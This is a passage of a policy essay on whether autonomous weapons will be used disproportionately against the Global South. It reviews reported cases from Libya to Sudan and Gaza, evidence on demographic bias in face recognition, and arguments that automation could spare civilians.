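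The panel did not establish that robots had hunted people by themselves, though several news outlets took this passage to mean that this might have happened for the first time. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or that any particular attack took place with the data link off, and its use of "or" leaves open the possibility that piloted drones did the killing. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) interprets the passage just as cautiously.

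Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge in which two specialists disagree. Kallenborn thinks the panel "heavily implies" that AI identified the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replies that "we don't necessarily know", and notes that howitzers and long-range missiles were hitting the same forces. The Verge also misread the panel when it reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", because the panel was referring to anti-aircraft systems.

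The panel based this part of its report on confidential military sources, UN mission reporting, published studies and social media. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But STM had advertised onboard machine learning that could respond to targets including a "person". Wreckage may not show whether a strike was autonomous because, as Kallenborn says, a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode.

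The panel held Türkiye responsible for sending the Kargu-2 in breach of a UN arms embargo. It also listed an Israeli-designed Harpy but did not say who had sent it. The Harpy is more clearly an autonomous weapon than the Kargu-2, because it circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any radar it detects without anyone approving the strike. Critics worry about it less because it targets radars, which civilians don't carry.

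Even if a Kargu-2 did select its targets in Libya without human control, the case fits the postcolonial argument poorly. Libyans were fighting Libyans, with foreign help on both sides, and the weapon came from Türkiye, another Southern state.

#### Nagorno-Karabakh

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside its borders that ethnic Armenians controlled. Azerbaijan used piloted Bayraktar TB2 drones from Türkiye and loitering munitions from Israel, including the Harop. The Harop can home in on radar by itself, but an operator can also watch through its camera and pick a target or call off the attack. No public evidence shows that a Harop selected people on its own.

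The TB2's camera system came from Canada, which cancelled exports of it in 2021 after finding that Azerbaijan had used it in the war. Few people would describe this as a war between North and South, although Azerbaijan belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement and Armenia does not.

#### Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine is the main counterexample to the claim that autonomous weapons will be used disproportionately against populations in the Global South. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both put AI into large numbers of cheap drones and used them against each other.

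Radio jamming is a large part of the reason for adding autonomy to drones. A pilot flies a first-person-view drone by watching its video feed, so the drone is useless if jamming cuts the link. The Kyiv Independent describes a solution called "last-mile targeting", in which the pilot clicks on a soldier or a bunker while the picture is still good, and the drone then steers itself to that object even if the signal fails. One Ukrainian company sells a vision module for such drones for about $70.

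A person chose the target, so these are not autonomous weapons. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets without help.

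Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near the town of Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024, in which Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. According to Шподарева's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (2026), the claim comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer who spoke to New Scientist. Nobody has confirmed it, and a developer has an interest in being seen as the first to do this.

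The second case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall in the city of Zaporizhzhia, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

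Investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition code inside the drone, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but that buyers can get it through resale markets. The investigators work for one side in the war, and the software may have targeted the petrol station without detecting the people who died. This is still much better evidence than anyone has produced for Libya.

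If both reports are right, two European armies tested autonomous weapons on each other before anyone could show that a rich state had tested one on a poor country. That counts against the prediction that militaries will use the Global South as their proving ground. It also suggests that wars between well-equipped armies create the most demand for autonomy, at least at first, because an army whose enemy cannot jam its drones can leave a pilot in control and has less need of it.

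Critics can reply that the use of AI drones could spread from Ukraine to the Global South once the software is cheap and proven, much as British bombing spread from the colonies to Germany.

### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of Lavender comes closer to what postcolonial critics predict. Hoppenbrouwers calls it "a prime example" of a developed economy using its technological advantage against an adversary in the Global South. But Lavender only recommended targets; people approved them and carried out the strikes.

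The fullest account comes from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, published in April 2024 by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. According to the officers, the software was trained on data about known militants, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely their data matched. Changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known militant could raise a person's score. Early in the war, the list held as many as 37,000 people.

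One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers also said that commanders at first accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. The officers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot test their figures. The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if the rules required a real check and officers under pressure often skipped it.

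In effect, Lavender automated the first step of a signature strike, the search for people who fit a pattern. One officer said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." That supports the argument that software distances people from killing, even though a human was still involved here. How much difference an autonomous weapon would make depends on how much the 20 seconds of human review affected the decision to strike.

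### Cheap drones in Southern wars

Ordinary drones have already spread within the South in the way that West African governments fear autonomous weapons will.

Sudan is the clearest case. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), a press release, reports that the UN Human Rights Office confirmed over 2,230 civilian deaths in the war between January and October 2026, over 1,630 of them (73%) caused by drones. The drone toll is about twice the Bureau's highest estimate for seven years of American strikes. In the first half of the year, the UN office documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities.

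allAfrica reported in October that both the army and its opponent, a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces, had carried out such attacks. In just over two weeks that autumn, the UN office attributed 29 drone strikes on power and fuel sites in 11 states to the paramilitaries, so long-range drone campaigns are not limited to recognised governments.

The UN office did not name the suppliers in its press release. Journalists and human rights groups have reported that the army uses Iranian and Turkish drones, and that the paramilitaries use Chinese-made drones that came through the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates deny arming the paramilitaries. If these reports are right, the main suppliers are all in the Global South, broadly defined.

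Turkish-made drones have also killed civilians elsewhere in Africa. *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*, by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies (allAfrica, 2026), reports that at least 57 died in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2022 and that 23, including 14 children, died in Somalia in 2024. It adds that such incidents "do not establish autonomous targeting". The published figures for Sudan do not show that any drone selected its own victims either.

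Pakistan, once a target of American strikes, now uses drones itself against militants inside its borders, according to New America. The last known American strike there was years ago.

The rival prediction is therefore half confirmed. Drones have reached Southern governments and at least one large armed group, and they have killed far more civilians than any American campaign outside the main war zones. No one has yet shown that these governments or groups have used autonomous ones. But the parts for autonomy are cheap, and Russia's purchase of a restricted computer suggests that export controls won't keep them out of Sudan for long.

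Suppliers can still influence who gets the finished weapons. A decolonial critic could add that Northern companies often supply the chips and cameras even when they don't make the drone. Those companies would then be partly responsible, though this would not make their governments the attackers.

### Compared with where people die in war

Counting conflicts and counting deaths give very different baselines for these cases. The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, only three of them in Europe. It estimated about 129,000 battle deaths that year, of which Russia's invasion of Ukraine accounted for about 76,000, or 59%. The South therefore had over 90% of the conflicts but only about 41% of the battle deaths. (These figures leave out people who die of hunger and disease, and wars such as Sudan's are hard to count.)

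Of the three attacks in which an autonomous weapon may have killed someone, one took place in the South. Given the South's 41% share, we would expect about 1.2. Even if all three had happened there, that would prove little, because chance alone would produce that result about 7% of the time. Three attacks are too few to show an excess or rule one out.

The record of their use may also over-represent Ukraine, where investigators take drones apart and foreign reporters cover what they find. Darfur has far fewer of both. If a drone chose its own target there, the UN would probably record the attack simply as a drone strike.

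The American campaigns are stronger evidence of unequal treatment. All 473 strikes in the official count hit people in the Global South. Al-Qaeda also had members in Hamburg and Madrid, where governments arrested suspects and put them on trial. Defenders of the strikes argue that Pakistan and Yemen could not or would not make arrests in the areas where militants lived. That may explain why the United States chose drones there, but it also means that people were exposed to missile strikes because they lived in weakly governed places.

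## Would autonomous weapons discriminate, or would they spare civilians?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an autonomous weapon makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. The closest evidence comes from civilian face recognition, where error rates can differ a hundredfold between ethnic groups in one program and hardly at all in another. Developers have good evidence that automation makes weapons more precise, but most of it concerns bridges, tanks and incoming shells. Even an unbiased weapon would flag more civilians per fighter where fighters are a smaller share of the population.

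### How bias could get in

Developers usually train the software in an AI weapon on labelled images or other sensor data until it can sort new data in the same way, and it may misjudge whatever the examples leave out. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) gives the example of software for recognising protected buildings, which could miss a mosque if its developers took Western churches as typical. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes how software that counts the civilians near a target may overlook wheelchair users if the examples include few of them, so that the commander thinks the area is emptier than it is.

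A sensor cannot detect whether somebody is a fighter. When fighters wear no uniform, developers have to rely on proxies, which are measurable traits they expect fighters to have, such as age, sex, dress or movement. Bruun and Bo mention prepaid phone cards, which a developer might associate with the enemy although many migrant workers use them. A group of men with rifles may be hunting or celebrating. Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) points out that software could also mistake women and children with partly covered faces for men of military age.

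Training labels can come from past military decisions. Suppose an army trains software on records of its own strikes, and those records count every man of fighting age as a militant, as American officials reportedly did during the drone campaigns. The software would learn to treat young men as militants, and it would look accurate if the army tested it against the same records. Blanchard and Bruun note that even correct records can mislead, because an army finds more targets in the communities it watches most closely.

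Software may also fail when an army uses it somewhere new. A program trained in the countryside may be inaccurate in a city, and Bode (2024) warns in *Falling under the radar* that the available military data may come from a single conflict. Ukraine is now probably the richest source of such data, and most of the people a drone films near the front there are soldiers. A program trained on that footage could be inaccurate over a market in the Sahel.

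Human reviewers catch some of these errors, but people tend to trust a computer's output (automation bias). American police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking because of a false face match, even though she was eight months pregnant and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that involved false matches. No person reviews an autonomous weapon's matches, so a false match leads straight to an attack.

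### Which weapons the racial argument fits

The Harpy, which dives onto radars, cannot discriminate by appearance because it detects only radar signals. Vehicles are harder to tell apart. A tank is military wherever it is, but militants and farmers may drive the same kind of pickup truck, so the software has to infer the difference from context. Bruun and Bo worry that software could similarly confuse a temporary command post with a religious gathering.

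The argument about racial bias applies most directly to weapons that recognise people, especially those that recognise faces. Skin colour affects the image from an ordinary camera, but it makes almost no difference to a thermal camera, which measures heat. A drone that finds people by their heat could still make more mistakes about some groups than others, because dress, tools and ways of gathering vary between cultures.

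### What tests of civilian software have found

The best-known early audit, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested three commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. The highest error rate was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women. For lighter-skinned men, no program's error rate exceeded 0.8%. Bode cites the audit as a test of face recognition, but the programs did not identify anyone.

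The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition programs in 2019. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. False positives are more worrying in weapons because they could lead to an attack on the wrong person. NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by less than a factor of 3. False positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people. Several Chinese programs did well with East Asian faces, which suggests that training data were part of the cause.

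NIST still runs the test, and its *FRTE Demographics* explains the method. The testers compare good portraits of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. They set each program's threshold, the similarity at which two faces count as a match, so that it makes about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. They then measure how much the false match rate differs between groups. NIST says the rates can differ because the training images included too few people from some groups. Bad lighting of dark skin mostly causes false negatives.

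More recent results come from Britain, where police search about 19 million custody photographs some 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory, the state's measurement institute, tested the program they used. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the program found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. But it was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

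A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the program's false match rates at one of the lower settings. When the person was not in the database being searched, the program still returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

Other programs do much better. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says shows no significant differences between groups at suitable settings. The laboratory also tested Apollo 4, which scans live video for people on a watchlist and is made by the Israeli company Corsight. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences by ethnicity, age or sex at the higher two of the three thresholds, but does not report this for the lowest.

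These results support the developers' argument that testing can reduce bias, but someone has to act on the test results. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that British police forces complained that a more accurate version of their search produced fewer suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep using the biased one. The ICO, the country's data regulator, learned of the bias about two years after the government had commissioned the test. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the delay "disappointing". An army short of targets would have the same reason to prefer a looser setting, and it would probably face less scrutiny from regulators.

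### From police searches to battlefields

Bode gives two reasons to expect similar bias in weapons: armies get much of their AI from civilian technology companies, and military programs use the same techniques, such as machine learning. This makes bias in weapons plausible, but we can't infer its size from police tests, because NIST tests whether two clear portraits show the same person, while a weapon would have to judge whether a distant, moving figure is a fighter.

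Facial recognition software that works well in a laboratory may be less accurate in a war. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli intelligence had used Corsight's software to identify people in Gaza. The software performed poorly with grainy footage and covered faces, and it sometimes flagged civilians as wanted Hamas members.

The closest thing to a published error rate for military targeting is the 10% that Israeli officers gave for Lavender, and that figure is not broken down by civilian group. Blanchard and Bruun call the humanitarian effects of bias in military AI "relatively underexplored".

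### Equal errors, unequal harm

A program can make errors at the same rate everywhere and still do more harm in some places. Suppose a weapon's software scans 10,000 people in each of two populations, and in both it flags 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. Population A lives near a front line and includes many soldiers, while Population B lives in a town where a few insurgents are hiding.

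| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 (20%) | 100 (1%) |
| Civilians | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Fighters correctly flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Civilians as a share of those flagged | 18% | 85% |

A civilian has the same 5% chance of being flagged in either place, so a test like NIST's would find no bias. But if the army attacked everyone flagged until it had hit 90 fighters, it would also hit about 20 civilians in A and 495 in B. If the software were also biased, and twice as likely to flag civilians in B as in A, it would flag 990 civilians in B.

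Many wars in the Global South are between a government and insurgents who live among civilians, so fighters are often a small share of the people being checked. Even an unbiased weapon could therefore hit more civilians per fighter there than in a war between two uniformed armies. Soldiers who make the same errors could do the same, so the weapon is not the only cause. But software lets an army check more people, so it can wrongly flag more of them.

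### What UN experts and governments have said

UN human rights experts have criticised autonomous weapons mostly on grounds other than race. Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, brought the subject to the General Assembly in 2010, according to *The risks of autonomous weapons*. His successor, Christof Heyns, took it to the Human Rights Council in 2013. The Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, later objected to weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". It recommended that states not develop or use them without first establishing that their use respects the right to life.

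E. Tendayi Achiume, then the UN's special rapporteur on racism, warned in 2020 that new digital technologies can deepen racial inequality, but she mainly discussed civilian uses such as policing and welfare. Human Rights Watch applies the argument to weapons in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). It expects them to discriminate because developers' prejudices can influence the programming and the choice of training data. It also says operators may be unable to correct a program's mistakes because they don't understand how it reached its decisions.

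Governments have mentioned race more directly, as Caribbean states did in their 2023 declaration. Blanchard and Bruun record that in 2022 ten states, including Argentina, Nigeria, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, warned the CCW about data that could amplify "gender and racial bias". In 2023 the Philippines asked for the expert group's report to spell out this risk, but the final text referred only to "unintended bias". UNIDIR's *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) finds that delegates had discussed bias since 2019, but the group's final documents in 2022 and 2023 did not mention gender bias.

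In March 2024, several states submitted a paper titled *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons* to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama as sponsors. Austria, Belgium and Uruguay also signed, and Cho (2024), in *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence*, counts ten states in all. The states argued that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities" and pointed to growing evidence of racial and gender bias in AI. Bode considers that month's debate the group's most substantive on bias so far.

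Five of those nine named sponsors are Northern and four are Latin American, so this worry does not come only from the South. Governments that share it are not always at odds with the main developers. In 2024 Canada also joined the United States, Britain and seven others in proposing draft rules based on existing humanitarian law.

It is unclear whether biased targeting is illegal in itself. Humanitarian law forbids armies to discriminate by race, religion or sex against people in their power, such as prisoners. Bruun and Bo report that lawyers are less sure whether this rule covers the choice of targets. But Bruun and Bo think armies may have to address bias anyway, because the law requires them to take constant care to spare civilians.

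### The case that autonomy spares civilians

The fullest statement of the developers' case is the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW talks. It starts from the fact that people already make deadly mistakes. Commanders may not know that civilians are near a target, or may honestly take them for fighters. The paper proposes five ways in which automation could help:

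- Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves if they do not find their target, so that they don't kill someone later.
- Software could search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians they would have missed.
- Planners could estimate a strike's likely damage in minutes instead of hours or days, and choose a safer weapon or angle of attack.
- Weapons that find and track their targets could hit them more accurately, with fewer and smaller warheads.
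- Robots could go ahead of soldiers, who would then less often have to shoot back in a hurry.

The paper gives the historical example of the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years with hundreds of sorties before destroying it with a handful of laser-guided bombs. It also describes a newer missile designed to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target. It argues that armies want such precision for their own reasons, since wasted force is expensive.

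The United States repeated its list of benefits two years later in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020). In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), it called obtaining those benefits one of the principal challenges for the talks.

Supporters also argue that machines feel no fear or anger. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long held that robots could therefore behave better than soldiers under fire. In 2013 Heyns called for a moratorium but accepted part of this argument, agreeing that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice. Some soldiers kill civilians out of racial hatred, so a machine without that hatred could be an improvement even if its software had some bias.

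Software is also easier to test than a soldier. A developer can measure a program's errors for each group, retrain it and measure again. In a 2023 directive, the Pentagon promised "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and Britain's defence ministry has named discriminatory outcomes as a particular concern, according to Blanchard and Bruun. The Washington think tank CNAS argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that a ban based on the technology of the day would make little sense, because the technology might improve. AI has improved enormously since then, which supports this argument.

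Developers and critics also disagree about the standard a weapon should meet. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, wanted the CCW to concentrate more on reducing mistaken attacks and less on the process of human control. *Because We Take Our Values to War* argues that compliance should also depend on whether weapons can be free of algorithmic bias. Bruun and Bo think removing all bias is nearly impossible, so that test could effectively ban weapons that recognise people. It is more useful to compare a weapon with the soldiers or pilots it would replace, provided that someone measures how both perform.

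### The critics' replies

Most of the American examples show that a weapon can hit a target a person has chosen, or can recognise an object such as a tank or an incoming shell. They do not show that a weapon can tell a fighter from a civilian, and accuracy does not protect a civilian whom the software has mistaken for a target. The evidence for precision is therefore strongest for weapons that do not have to identify people, and the racial-bias argument applies least to those weapons.

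Accuracy also does not determine where a government uses its weapons. If every American drone strike in Pakistan and Yemen had killed only militants, many civilians would have survived, but people in both countries would still have lived under the drones.

More precise weapons could raise the total number of civilian deaths if they make attacks cheaper or politically easier. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a year and kills one civilian in each, on average. If autonomous weapons halve that rate but the army carries out 300 strikes a year, civilian deaths rise from 100 to 150. In this example, the developers' argument holds only if the army carries out fewer than 200 strikes a year. Nobody can yet say how autonomous weapons would change the number of strikes, and the 2018 paper covers the benefits of each attack but does not address how many more attacks there might be.

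Critics also doubt that developers will do the testing they promise. Reaching Critical Will's *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI* says that the world's largest AI producers are rejecting attempts to reduce bias. That claim is too sweeping, since governments still buy programs and test them for fairness, as Britain's did. The stronger complaint is that armies rarely publish error rates or full strike records, so outsiders cannot check claims of precision or bias.

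Developers could support their case with field data showing that autonomous attacks kill fewer civilians than similar attacks by piloted weapons, and that yearly civilian deaths do not rise. Critics could support theirs with an independent test that uses a weapon's own sensors to film people from the regions where armies expect to use it, in their usual clothes and surroundings. Higher false positive rates for some groups would confirm the bias argument for that weapon, and equal rates would count against it. The test would need to use the army's combat threshold, because a program that treats groups equally at a strict threshold may not do so at a looser one.
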